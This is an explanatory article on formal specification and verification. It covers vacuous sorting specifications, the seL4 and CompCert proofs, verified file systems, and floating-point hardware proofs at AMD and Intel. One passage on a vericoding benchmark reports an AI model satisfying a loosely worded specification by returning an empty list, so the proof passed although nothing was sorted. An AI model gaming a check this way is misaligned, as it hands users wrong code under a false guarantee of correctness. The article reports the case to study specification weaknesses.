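# Formal specification as the limit on AI-assisted software verification

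## What do formal specification and formal verification mean?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what it should. Engineers first write a formal specification, which states in a mathematical language what the system must do or must never do. They then build a proof that the system, or a mathematical description of it, meets the specification, and a computer program checks every step. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a test tries only one. The best-known verified systems are the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert C compiler, along with a good deal of hardware and cryptographic code.

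People in the field use the word "specification" loosely. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar where some specialists reserved the word for a description of expected behaviour and others applied it to nearly anything, including the code itself. A proof needs a narrower kind of specification, a statement precise enough that any given output either satisfies it or does not.

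### A sorting function, specified twice

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. That wish is the intent, and it exists whether or not anyone writes it down. The program is the code that should fulfil it. The specification comes between the two, and a natural first attempt is "the output is in order". In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne explains that this has to mean that for any two positions i and j in the output, if i < j, then the number at i is no greater than the number at j.

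A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list passes, because the empty list has no two positions that could be in the wrong order. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* defines "in order" differently, by building up from small cases: the empty list is in order, any list with one number is in order, and a longer list is in order if its first number is no greater than its second and everything after the first is in order. The first rule alone is enough to prove the program correct, in a proof that is about one line long and contains no mistake. A specification like this is vacuous, meaning that it requires so little that a wrong program can satisfy it.

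The missing half is that the output must be a rearrangement (a permutation) of the input, with the same numbers, each occurring as often as before. The definition in Software Foundations has both halves:

*f* is a correct sorting function if, for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l* and *f*(*l*) is in order.

For the input [3, 1, 2], the empty-list program returns a list without the 3, so its output is not a rearrangement of the input. Because the specification covers every list, this one failure makes it impossible to prove that the program meets the specification. A list of numbers has only one rearrangement in ascending order, so any two programs that meet both conditions return the same output for the same input, whatever method they use. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two-part definition for a quite different algorithm.

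A small mistake in the wording of a specification can let incorrect programs pass verification. In *Insertion sort (arrays)*, Filliâtre verifies a function that sorts an array in place, so his second condition compares the array with its *old* contents. Without the word "old", the condition would compare the array with itself, and every program would satisfy it.

The empty-list program has passed verification in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof to match each. One specification was for a function that sorts a list and removes repeats. It required the output to be in order and to contain a number x exactly when x is in the input *and occurs once in the output*. An empty output satisfies the second condition because both sides of it are false for every x. The model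 returned the empty list, and the proof checker correctly accepted the proof. Human reviewers miss such gaps too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Experts had rated it "strong", but the empty list also satisfies it.

The sorting example separates a wrong program from a wrong specification:

| Program | Specification | Can a proof succeed? | Where is the fault? |
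|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | In order, and a rearrangement | Yes | Nowhere |
| Always returns the empty list | In order, and a rearrangement | No | In the program |
| Always returns the empty list | In order | Yes | In both |
| Insertion sort | *Strictly* increasing, and a rearrangement | No | In the specification |

The last row fails because the input [2, 2] has no strictly increasing rearrangement. People usually notice this kind of error because the proof fails and they look for the reason. When a specification demands too little, the proof succeeds, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the error.

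### What the proof is about, and what it takes on trust

A formal proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the machine or its surroundings, rather than the code running on a chip. Models leave out details that can affect whether the code works. For example, Wayne points out that regrouping a sum is safe in ordinary arithmetic but can break a program in C++. If INT_MAX is the largest value an int can hold, (−1 + INT_MAX) + 1 is fine, but −1 + (INT_MAX + 1) has no defined result. C++ code can therefore be wrong even when there is a valid proof that it works with unlimited integers.

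Nobody has to trust the author of a proof, human or AI, because a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Designers keep the checker small. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn explains that Lean users write proofs with an elaborate set of tools, and that Lean then translates the result into a minimal language that a small "kernel" checks.

The trusted base is everything that must still be trusted after a proof has been checked. According to the Lean reference manual, even its strictest checking procedure relies on the logic being sound, the kernel implementing it correctly, the surrounding tools working, and the theorem being stated correctly. Axioms must also be trusted, since the manual shows that a user who adds one false axiom can prove that 2 = 5. For a verified program, the trusted base usually also includes the hardware, and often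 the compiler.

Unlike the other items on this list, the specification does not become more reliable with better checking. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is enthusiastic about letting AI write proofs because a checker can reject the bad ones, but he singles out a mistake in the specification as an error the checker cannot catch.

### Verification, validation and the world outside

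Verification means checking whether the program meets the specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm with the usual mnemonic, from 1984, in which verification is "am I building the product right?" and validation is "am I building the right product?"

Unlike verification, validation cannot end in a theorem, because it compares a specification with an intention in somebody's head. *Insertion Sort*, an older edition of the sorting chapter, acknowledges this. It gives two definitions of "in order" and has students prove them equivalent, which raises confidence in both without proving that either is right. Lahiri gives an example that logic cannot settle. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every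 number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Both readings have clean specifications, and only the user knows which one they meant.

Once a program acts on the physical world, the specification and the intent are not even about the same things. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how they connect, and Zave gives their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* as the mature version. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the condition as

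E, S ⊢ R

The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true in the world. E stands for the assumptions about the environment, the facts that hold whatever the software does. S is the specification, which may refer only to events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as a switch the machine can throw or a sensor it can read. The symbol ⊢ means R follows from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the environment.

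In Jackson's example, the customer wants a lift to stop at the floor where somebody pressed the button. The software controls only the motor and can read a sensor at each floor. The specification (S) for an upward trip is roughly to set the motor to "up", switch it on, and switch it off when the sensor at the right floor comes on. Showing that this satisfies the requirement also takes facts about the lift (E). Jackson supposes that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car then halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If the brakes wear and the car coasts for 12 inches, it stops nearly four inches too high. The software still meets S, and a proof of that is still valid, but the requirement is not met because E is no longer true.

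Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. For example, the customer might also want the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Jackson observes that this requirement is easy to formalise but that no software can meet it on conventional equipment, because the machine has no way to detect which passenger left.

Jackson also explains why S is generally easier to formalise than R or E. People can disagree about whether one car "hit" another in traffic, but engineers built the keyboard so that it is clear whether somebody hit a key. He notes that for the developers of an operating system kernel, the environment is the rest of the computer and the programs running on it, so most of their E is already close to mathematics.

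### Three kinds of tool

A model checker takes a model of a system and a property, and explores the states that the model can reach. If some sequence of steps breaks the property, the tool prints the sequence, which makes it very useful for finding bugs. Large systems are hard to check because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. Donaldson describes several ways of shrinking the search, but none removes the problem.

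Automatic program verifiers, such as Dafny and Verus, work on the program text. Alongside the code, the programmer writes what must be true before and after each function runs, and gives each loop an invariant, a statement that is true before and after each iteration. The tool translates the code and these annotations into formulas, and a solver searches for a proof automatically. Finding the invariant can take some thought. Insertion sort, for example, shifts numbers along to make room for the one it is inserting, so during the shifting the array is not a rearrangement of the original. Filliâtre's invariant is that the array would be a rearrangement if the number being inserted were put into the gap. Solvers are also sensitive to small changes. Donaldson reports that merely renaming identifiers can make a proof that used to work fail.

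Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean leave most of the argument to the user, who can make it as intricate as the problem needs. This takes work, and how much depends partly on how the user phrases the specification. The two definitions of "in order" above are equivalent, yet Software Foundations warns that insertion sort is much harder to prove correct using the definition about positions than the one about small cases.

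### How much to prove

Engineers can use any of these tools to prove weaker or stronger properties. A relatively weak one is crash freedom, which means that the program never crashes, misuses memory or fails an assertion on any allowed input. Engineers rarely have to write a specification for this, because nearly the same one suits every program. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, gives the example of Rust. The Rust compiler already enforces the absence of memory errors, a large part of crash freedom, on code in the language's safe subset. A much stronger property is functional correctness, which means that the program gives the specified result for every allowed input. Many properties fall between these two. Wayne contrasts proving that a login system never crashes or accepts a wrong password with also proving that it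 locks the account after three wrong attempts.

The program that always returns the empty list never crashes, but it does not sort. Even functional correctness does not guarantee a usable program, because the full sorting specification sets no limit on running time.

Engineers often state the functional correctness of a large system as refinement. They write an abstract description of the system and prove that the description allows everything the detailed system does. For example, the abstract description of a function that sorts employees by surname might allow two people called Smith to appear in either order. A program that always keeps the Smiths in their original order refines that description, but a program that omits one of them does not. Refinement proofs can also be chained, from the abstract description to a detailed design and from the design to the code, so that the code never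 does anything the abstract description forbids.

### Where proofs have succeeded

Compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries are the usual examples of successful verification. Galois says this is because their specifications are natural to write, and that such systems are a tiny, unrepresentative niche. Nobody can say formally what a web browser is. Wayne noticed a similar pattern in recent successes, where there was an obvious way to express what people wanted. CompCert's specification, for example, amounts to "this will never miscompile".

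Donaldson, by contrast, says formal methods had so little practical impact almost always because of scale: proofs were enormous, searches were intractable, and tools and teams were hard to build. Past successes alone don't show whether scale or specification was the obstacle, because a microkernel is both smaller than a browser and easier to describe. If it was scale, verification should spread well into ordinary software once AI makes proofs easy to produce. Galois' essay predicts instead that people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because proofs have succeeded mainly where specifications were easy to write.

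## What was specified in verified operating systems and compilers?

The seL4 project published the number of lines of specification, code and proof it produced and the time each took, which is enough detail to test whether kernels are easy to specify. CompCert's specification is much shorter than seL4's, and file systems turned out to be harder to specify than either seL4 or CompCert.

### seL4 from description to binary

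A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by leaving device drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel mostly manages memory, passes messages and decides which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor. A program can use a kernel object only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the operations its holder may perform.

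*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) describes the whole chain of proofs. The top level is the abstract specification, about 4,900 lines in the language of the Isabelle proof assistant. It specifies how every kernel operation affects the kernel's state, down to the binary format of the arguments, but not how the kernel achieves that effect.

The system call "receive", with which a thread asks for a message, is a fair sample. The definition in General Dynamics C4 Systems' *System Calls* (2014), one file of the specification, comes to roughly this when the thread is receiving from an endpoint, the kernel object where senders and receivers meet:

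1. Read the address of a capability from one of the calling thread's registers, and look the capability up.
2. If there is no such capability, or it does not carry the right to receive, raise a fault.
3. If a sender is already waiting at the endpoint, transfer its message to the caller.
4. If no sender is waiting, suspend the caller until one arrives.

In *Splitting the seL4 Specification*, Sewell (2025) gives a similar outline and warns that it omits many cases. After handling the call, the kernel also runs its scheduler, which may pick a different thread to run next.

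A kernel's specification is much more complex than the two-line specification of sorting. A kernel has a large state that each call changes differently, so its specification is itself a kind of program, written with sets and functions instead of pointers.

The executable specification sits below the abstract specification and fixes the algorithms and data structures. In the abstract specification, for example, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or a special idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority down, and threads of equal priority take turns. The operating system developers wrote this layer as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and ran it on a hardware simulator. A tool then translated it into Isabelle. The developers rewrote the kernel in C by hand, partly for speed and partly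 because the software needed to run any Haskell program is much bigger than seL4.

Klein and colleagues proved refinement between each layer and the next. They defined a relation R that links each state of the detailed system to the abstract states it can represent. For example, a linked list full of pointers might represent a tree. Writing s for a detailed state and σ for an abstract one, they proved for every possible step that

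if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

The proof must show that whatever the detailed system does next, the abstract one could have done too. Then, if the two start in related states, they stay related however long they run. The scheduler meets this condition because the abstract version may pick any ready thread, including the one at the front of the highest-priority queue. The hard part is showing that the queues always agree with the rest of the kernel's data. Facts like this are called invariants, and every kernel operation must preserve them. The team proved more than 150 of them, which took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to the memory they can reach, so the theorem also holds when those programs are malicious.

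The original seL4 proof, finished in 2009, covered the C code but assumed that the compiler was correct. To remove that assumption, a later project built tools that translate the compiled binary into logic and use automatic solvers to check each function against the C. The translation relies on a model of the ARM processor that had been compared extensively with real chips. At a modest optimisation setting of the GCC compiler, the check succeeded for the originally verified functions, apart from some hardware routines that the team already assumed were correct. At the setting seL4 normally uses, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014.

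| Layer | Size in 2009 | Time to write | Proof linking it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months | None |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, generated from 5,700 of Haskell | 2 person-years for the Haskell, 3 person-months for the translation | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months | 55,000 lines, 3 person-years |
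| Binary | | Compiler output | Mostly automatic, 2 person-years to build |

Another nine person-years went into general tools and libraries, so the proof down to the C code took about 20 person-years in total, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a second kernel of the same kind would take only six person-years.

### How much of that was specification?

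Four months is under 2% of the total, but this understates the effort spent on specification, because much of the work of getting the specification right was counted as proof. The first refinement proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these dealt with bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The C proof led to further corrections, including 34 for implementation limits that users of the kernel needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers.

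The proofs also exposed many ordinary bugs. Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the executable specification, or places somebody had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one piece of code checked for zero. None of these bugs came from a flawed algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with those.

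The proof assumes that the hardware works, the handwritten assembly code is correct, and the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one for address translations. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The functional correctness proof shows that the seL4 kernel meets its specification, but nobody can read the specification's 4,900 lines and see whether one program could ever access another's data. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, asked on its website whether the proof made the kernel secure and answered "Not yet, really", because "secure" first needed a formal definition. The later security theorems provided several such definitions.

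Integrity is the simpler property. The system's designer writes a policy that sorts threads and kernel objects into groups and lists what each group may do to the others, such as read, write or send. Under the integrity theorem, when the kernel acts for a thread, it changes only what the policy lets that thread change. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* calls this an upper bound on write operations. A companion theorem shows that no thread can gain more authority than the policy allows. A kernel that ignored every request would satisfy both theorems, so neither guarantees that the kernel does anything useful. They complement functional correctness and are short enough for a person to judge.

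Confidentiality is harder to state, because a single run does not show what information a program has obtained. *Closing the gap* (2013) explains it by comparing two runs that start out identical except for one value, X, in the memory of process A. If everything process B can observe is always the same in both runs, B cannot infer X.

This property also exposed a problem with refinement. Suppose a specification lets a program set its variable v1 to either 0 or 1, and the implementation chooses by looking at somebody else's secret variable v2:

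if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;

Both outcomes are allowed, so the implementation refines the specification even though it leaks the secret. The abstract specification of seL4 left many choices of this kind open, including the scheduler's. Klein and colleagues had to write a second version without the choices that user programs could observe, and repair the earlier proofs to match, which took 18.5 person-months. They also changed the scheduler to rotate between groups of threads on a fixed timetable. Confidentiality took nearly 41 person-months in all, compared with about seven for integrity and its companion property. Leaving choices open is usually good because it keeps a specification short and allows optimisation, but here the right amount to leave open depended on a property that nobody had yet written down.

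The theorem holds only for systems configured in a particular way. For example, all interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to poll their devices for events.

### CompCert and the meaning of C

CompCert, developed mainly by Xavier Leroy in France, translates C into machine instructions, and most of it has a proof in Rocq. Its central theorem concerns any source program S whose behaviour C defines. If the compiler turns S into a compiled program T, then

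behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)

A program's behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it stops. The theorem requires the compiled program's behaviours to be a subset of the source program's, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the expression f() + g() may print either "ab" or "ba", and the compiler can pick one. This is refinement again, with the source program as the abstract description.

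CompCert's correctness theorem doesn't mention optimisations or register allocation. Each source program serves as the specification for its own translation, and a new optimisation has to meet the same condition as the old ones. The seL4 team, by contrast, had to decide and write down what each kernel call does. CompCert's theorem has a gap, because a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, but this flaw would be obvious the first time someone used the compiler.

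The difficulty lies in defining "behaviours". Both languages need a formal meaning, but C's official definition is a long document in English. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard, where a program loses its meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. A formal definition of C has to state exactly which cases belong to each category.

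The seL4 team also needed a formal definition of C, and defined a large subset of the language that excluded goto, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable. Their definition did not match CompCert's. Kernels have to turn plain numbers into memory addresses, which the C standard effectively forbids. Klein and colleagues allowed this in their definition, but understood CompCert's to require strict conformance to the standard. CompCert compiled the kernel as they expected, but its correctness theorem did not apply. Although each project had specified its own part carefully, the combination crashed on the first attempt because the scripts that assemble the final binary relied on GCC behavior that the standard does not guarantee. The problem was easy to fix.

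### Testing a verified compiler

Yang and colleagues spent three years fuzzing C compilers, which means testing them with very many automatically generated inputs. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and do not depend on choices that C leaves to the compiler, so every correct compiler for the same kind of machine should give the same output. If one compiler's output differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. The method needs no formal specification of C, although Csmith grew to 40,000 lines largely because it had to avoid the hazards listed in C's informal specification.

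Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. The locations of the bugs are more informative than the counts, which partly reflect effort. The team concentrated on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly, and soon moved on from the commercial compilers.

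"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in front-end code that the proof did not yet cover. One affected a function that tests whether −1 is at most (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should always be true, but the compiled code returned false. Partly in response to these bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

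Another two bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the offset −44,432, which does not fit in the instruction's 16-bit offset field. The model omitted that limit, so the proof applied to a processor that accepts a wider range of offsets than the real one. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. There were also a handful of crashes.

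Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of the other compilers, where most optimisation happens, but none in CompCert's middle stages. After about six processor-years of testing, it could not make the early 2011 development version of CompCert produce wrong code. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so this evidence covers only a subset of C. It is still some of the best independent evidence that verification works, because it comes from people who were trying to break the compiler.

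Yang and colleagues' "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" also suggests that specifying a compiler takes work. It argues that verification tools could not catch the bugs in ordinary compilers because nobody had written down precisely when each optimisation is safe. CompCert's overall theorem was easy to state, but proving it forced the developers to work out those conditions one by one. Regehr, one of the creators of Csmith, later added that confidence in CompCert still depends on its models of C and of the x86 processor being right.

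### File systems and crashes

A file system has to meet its guarantees even when the power fails, and ordinary specifications are badly suited to that. They relate the state before a call to the state after it returns, but if the machine crashes partway through, the call never returns. Disks add to the problem by holding recent writes in temporary memory and storing them in whatever order is quickest. If a program has written to n different blocks and none of the writes is certain to be permanent yet, a crash can leave any of 2ⁿ combinations on the disk.

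FSCQ, which Chen, Ziegler and colleagues at MIT presented in 2015, was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. Its developers first had to extend the specification language. Besides the usual conditions on the state before and after it runs, each procedure has a crash condition that describes every state the disk might be in if the machine stops partway through. The file system records planned changes in a log before making them, and after a restart a recovery procedure either completes them from the log or discards them. The machine can also crash during recovery, so the recovery procedure must work when restarted from its own unfinished results. The developers could then prove the property users care about, which is that after recovery an interrupted operation has happened completely or not at all.

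The MIT group also had to decide what its file system should guarantee after a crash. Many programs save a document by writing a new file and then renaming it over the old one. If the disk records the new name before the new contents, a crash can leave the user with an empty file. POSIX, the standard that defines file operations on Unix-like systems, does not clearly specify whether a file system may allow this, and real file systems differ. The vagueness matters most for fast file systems, which delay writes and let programs call fsync when they need data to be safe. In 2017, much the same group verified a faster successor, DFSCQ, and described the key challenge as writing a specification that did not expose the file system's internals.

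Yggdrasil, a tool for verifying file systems built by Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt and colleagues at the University of Washington in 2016, needs no handwritten proofs. A solver checks a version of refinement that includes crashes, meaning that every disk state the implementation can leave behind, after any crash and recovery, must be one that the specification allows. If the check fails, the tool shows a counterexample. To keep the solver's task manageable, the developers had to build the file system in layers and limit each operation to a bounded number of steps. They also still had to write the specification, define what counts as a consistent disk, and choose what should survive a crash.

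### Outside the proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, so most of an operating system built on it runs outside the kernel, and so does most of what remains unverified. In September 2025, proofs were under way for the drivers and supporting library of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, but the programs running on top remained unverified. According to Sewell, even a simple exchange of messages between two programs on seL4 was hard to verify, and he knew of nobody who had done it. He attributes the difficulty to the form of the specification, in which the kernel completes a waiting thread's call while acting for the thread that sends the message. This is convenient for proving the kernel correct but makes it awkward to reason about either program, so he is splitting each kernel step into smaller ones.

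seL4's formal models do not include time, so the confidentiality theorem does not rule out a program learning secrets from how long things take. For systems that must react quickly, Klein and colleagues used a separate analysis of the binary to bound the delay before the kernel responds to an interrupt. Their first bounds were around one second. After they redesigned parts of the kernel, the bound fell to 481 microseconds on their test board, where the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. By 2014 they had not yet verified all of the changes.

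seL4 and CompCert have been used in practice despite these limits. Boeing flew an autonomous helicopter with seL4 on board in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built a vehicle operating system on seL4. L4.verified, the public repository of the seL4 proofs, now covers five processor variants, and the proofs for ARM are the most complete. The German company AbsInt sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU has used it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. FSCQ and Yggdrasil remained research prototypes.

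In *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) used FSCQ to test general-purpose language models, giving them the theorems from its development and asking for the proofs. The models of the time proved a little over a third of the theorems. The MIT team had already written the definitions, crash conditions and theorem statements, so the models only had to supply the proofs.

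## Why was hardware an early success?

In *Floating-Point Verification*, Harrison (2007) described formal verification as widely practised in the hardware industry but limited in software to a few safety-critical niches, such as avionics. The seL4 team finished its first proof two years later. Harrison worked at Intel, which had concentrated its formal verification on arithmetic circuits since an expensive mistake in one of them.

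### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that three Pentium computers gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while an older machine got it right. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to the chip's circuitry. Intel's testers had found the fault that May but thought it trivial, because only about one random division in nine billion went wrong, usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy, which made the publicity worse. In December it agreed to replace every faulty Pentium, at a cost of $475 million.

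The Pentium did long division in base 4, choosing one digit of the answer at a time. To choose a digit, it looked up the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder in a table with 2,048 entries. A slightly wrong digit did no harm, because digits could be negative and the next one could correct the error. But five entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct. Intel blamed a script for dropping the entries on their way into the chip. The pattern on the chip fits a different explanation, that somebody used the wrong formula for the edge of the table. Divisions reach the five bad entries only after an unlikely run of carries, so random tests almost never hit them.

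*Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019) reports that Intel began proving properties of its floating-point hardware in 1996. Its competitor AMD was doing the same.

### A specification in one line

The engineers had a specification to hand. IEEE 754, a standard from 1985, requires each basic operation to behave "as if it first produced an intermediate result correct to infinite precision" and then rounded it. For division, Russinoff (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, writes this as

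v = rnd(a/b, rc, pc)

where v is the computed result, rc is the rounding mode (to the nearest number, towards zero and so on) and pc is the precision.

Once someone has chosen the rounding mode and the precision, a division has exactly one right answer. For example, 1/3 in binary is 0.01010101…, which goes on forever. With four significant bits, the closest numbers on either side are 0.01010 (0.3125 in decimal) and 0.01011 (0.34375). Rounding to nearest must give 0.34375, because 1/3 (0.3333…) is closer to it, and rounding towards zero must give 0.3125.

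A circuit never holds the infinite expansion, so its designers have to make sure that its approximations always end up on the correct side of the rounding boundary. AMD's K5 processor used a 32-step program for this. It looks up a rough value of 1/d in a table, improves it twice with Newton's method, computes four pieces of the quotient and adds them up. The additions before the final one use a special rounding that sets the last bit to 1 whenever something non-zero has been cut off, so that the final rounding can take the lost part into account. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, proved that for all p and non-zero d in the chip's extended-precision format,

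divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)

One step of the proof checks by calculation that the K5's lookup table has a sufficiently accurate entry for every divisor. The check takes about a hundredth of a second, and would have failed if an entry had been missing, as in the Pentium's table.

The theorem covers only part of the IEEE 754 standard. The "round" on both sides of its equation is a model of the K5's rounding circuit, and Moore and colleagues did not prove that this circuit rounds as the standard requires. They relied on exhaustive testing for infinities and other special values.

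Russinoff verified the next design, the K7, which divides directly in hardware. His proof took some 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas, and early attempts at it exposed two design flaws that had survived about 80 million tests. He could not even write the one-line specification for square roots, because his proof tool, ACL2, had fractions but no irrational numbers. He instead proved that if ℓ and h are non-negative fractions with ℓ² ≤ b ≤ h², then the computed root w of b satisfies

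rnd(ℓ, rc, pc) ≤ w ≤ rnd(h, rc, pc)

If √b is irrational, fractions close enough to it on either side round to the same number, so w must be that number.

Harrison considers floating-point arithmetic an especially natural target because people already agree on what it should do. He explains that the proofs are hard because the specification is about real numbers while the circuit operates on bits, and the automatic tools that work well on circuits cannot express much of the mathematics that connects the two. Intel therefore combined these tools with a general theorem prover.

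### Comparing circuits and checking properties

Most of a chip is not arithmetic. For the other parts, Harrison gives two technical reasons for hardware's head start, besides the cost of errors that nobody can patch. Chip designs are more modular than most software, and more of the proofs can run automatically. Automation is easier partly because a circuit has a fixed number of memory elements and therefore finitely many states.

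Equivalence checking compares two versions of a design. For example, a designer might replace the circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which has three gates, with a AND (b OR c), which has two. Trying all eight combinations of inputs shows that the two circuits always agree. An instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to try, so tools work with formulas instead. One method converts each circuit's function into a standard form called a binary decision diagram, and identical functions always produce identical diagrams. Multiplication and division are usually too complex for this method unless engineers break the problem into parts.

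A harder form of equivalence checking, called sequential equivalence checking, allows the two designs being compared to differ in what they store during a computation. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* describes how Arm used it on its multiplication, division and square-root units. Each specification was a reference implementation, a simpler model that the optimised circuit had to match. This spares engineers from writing a formal specification from scratch, but any mistake in the reference implementation becomes part of the specification.

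Property checking does require engineers to add assertions to the design, such as "two devices never get permission to use the shared bus in the same clock cycle". A model checker then searches for violations. Each assertion covers only a small part of the behaviour, so a design can need a great many.

Researchers now have AI models write these assertions from design documents, and much of the difficulty is in judging whether the assertions are good. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that a weak, vacuous or misinterpreted assertion may still be provable. Suppose a model writes "if a request arrives while the queue is full, the circuit rejects it". If the engineers have set the tool to assume that the queue never fills up, this assertion is provable even for a circuit that cannot reject anything. According to the survey, mutation testing provides stronger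 evidence than a proof on the correct design alone. Testers insert faults into the design and check whether the assertions fail. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) applies equivalence checking to the assertions themselves, with a benchmark that uses formal tools to compare properties.

### Proof instead of testing at Intel

Intel went furthest with the execution cluster of its Core i7, the part of each core that carries out the calculations for every microinstruction (one of the small steps into which a processor breaks a program's instructions). *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel made proof the main way of checking this part. Intel still ran simulations early on, but dropped what is normally the main stage of testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation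 they can think of and run random tests until they have covered them all. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, and verifying it took about 20 person-years, with a team at most slightly larger than a typical testing team.

The main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator gives each wire a 0 or a 1, while a symbolic one can give it a formula such as "a and not b", so a single run covers many inputs at once. For each microinstruction, Kaivola and colleagues proved a statement of the form

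assumptions ⇒ (result = spec(operation, inputs))

The team proved the assumptions about the inside of the cluster separately, using an invariant with about 800 parts. Other assumptions were about the rest of the chip, like the environment assumptions in Jackson's lift. The team checked these during simulations of the whole chip, and had to correct many of them as a result.

Writing the specifications was a large part of the work, even though Intel's manual already described its instructions in two volumes. The internal operations that programmers never see took the most effort, because they often lacked precise documentation. The manual also left some results undefined, but older chips had always behaved in a particular way in those cases, and new chips had to match that behavior to stay compatible.

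The proofs missed five bugs:

| Bug | Why the proofs missed it | Where Intel caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when passing on negative infinity | The specification left this case open | Manufactured chips |
| One thread's setting overwrote another's | Nobody had finished the proof | Manufactured chips |
| Wrong type of fault for certain memory accesses | The cluster correctly followed an internal protocol that was itself wrong | Manufactured chips |
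| False warning of an inexact result | Design and specification both came from an older project and lacked the same change | Whole-chip simulation |
| Reading a constant corrupted a later comparison | Nobody had finished the proof | Whole-chip simulation |

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications and the other two to unfinished work. Even so, fewer bugs reached manufactured chips from this cluster than from any other part of the processor. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive verification of execution engines as standard practice in virtually all of Intel's Core projects over the previous two decades.

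But engineers still check whole chips mainly by simulation, which is very slow. The simulated Core i7 ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real chip, so all the simulation Intel did on a large server farm before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real operation.

### Turning processor manuals into specifications

A processor's instruction set architecture defines what each instruction does, so that the same software runs on every chip in the family. Manufacturers have to publish it. They traditionally did so in prose and pseudocode, in manuals that had reached 6,300 pages for Armv8-A (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, 2019). Many research groups coped by formalising only the instructions they needed. These partial models can contain errors, such as the missing limit on offsets in CompCert's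 PowerPC model.

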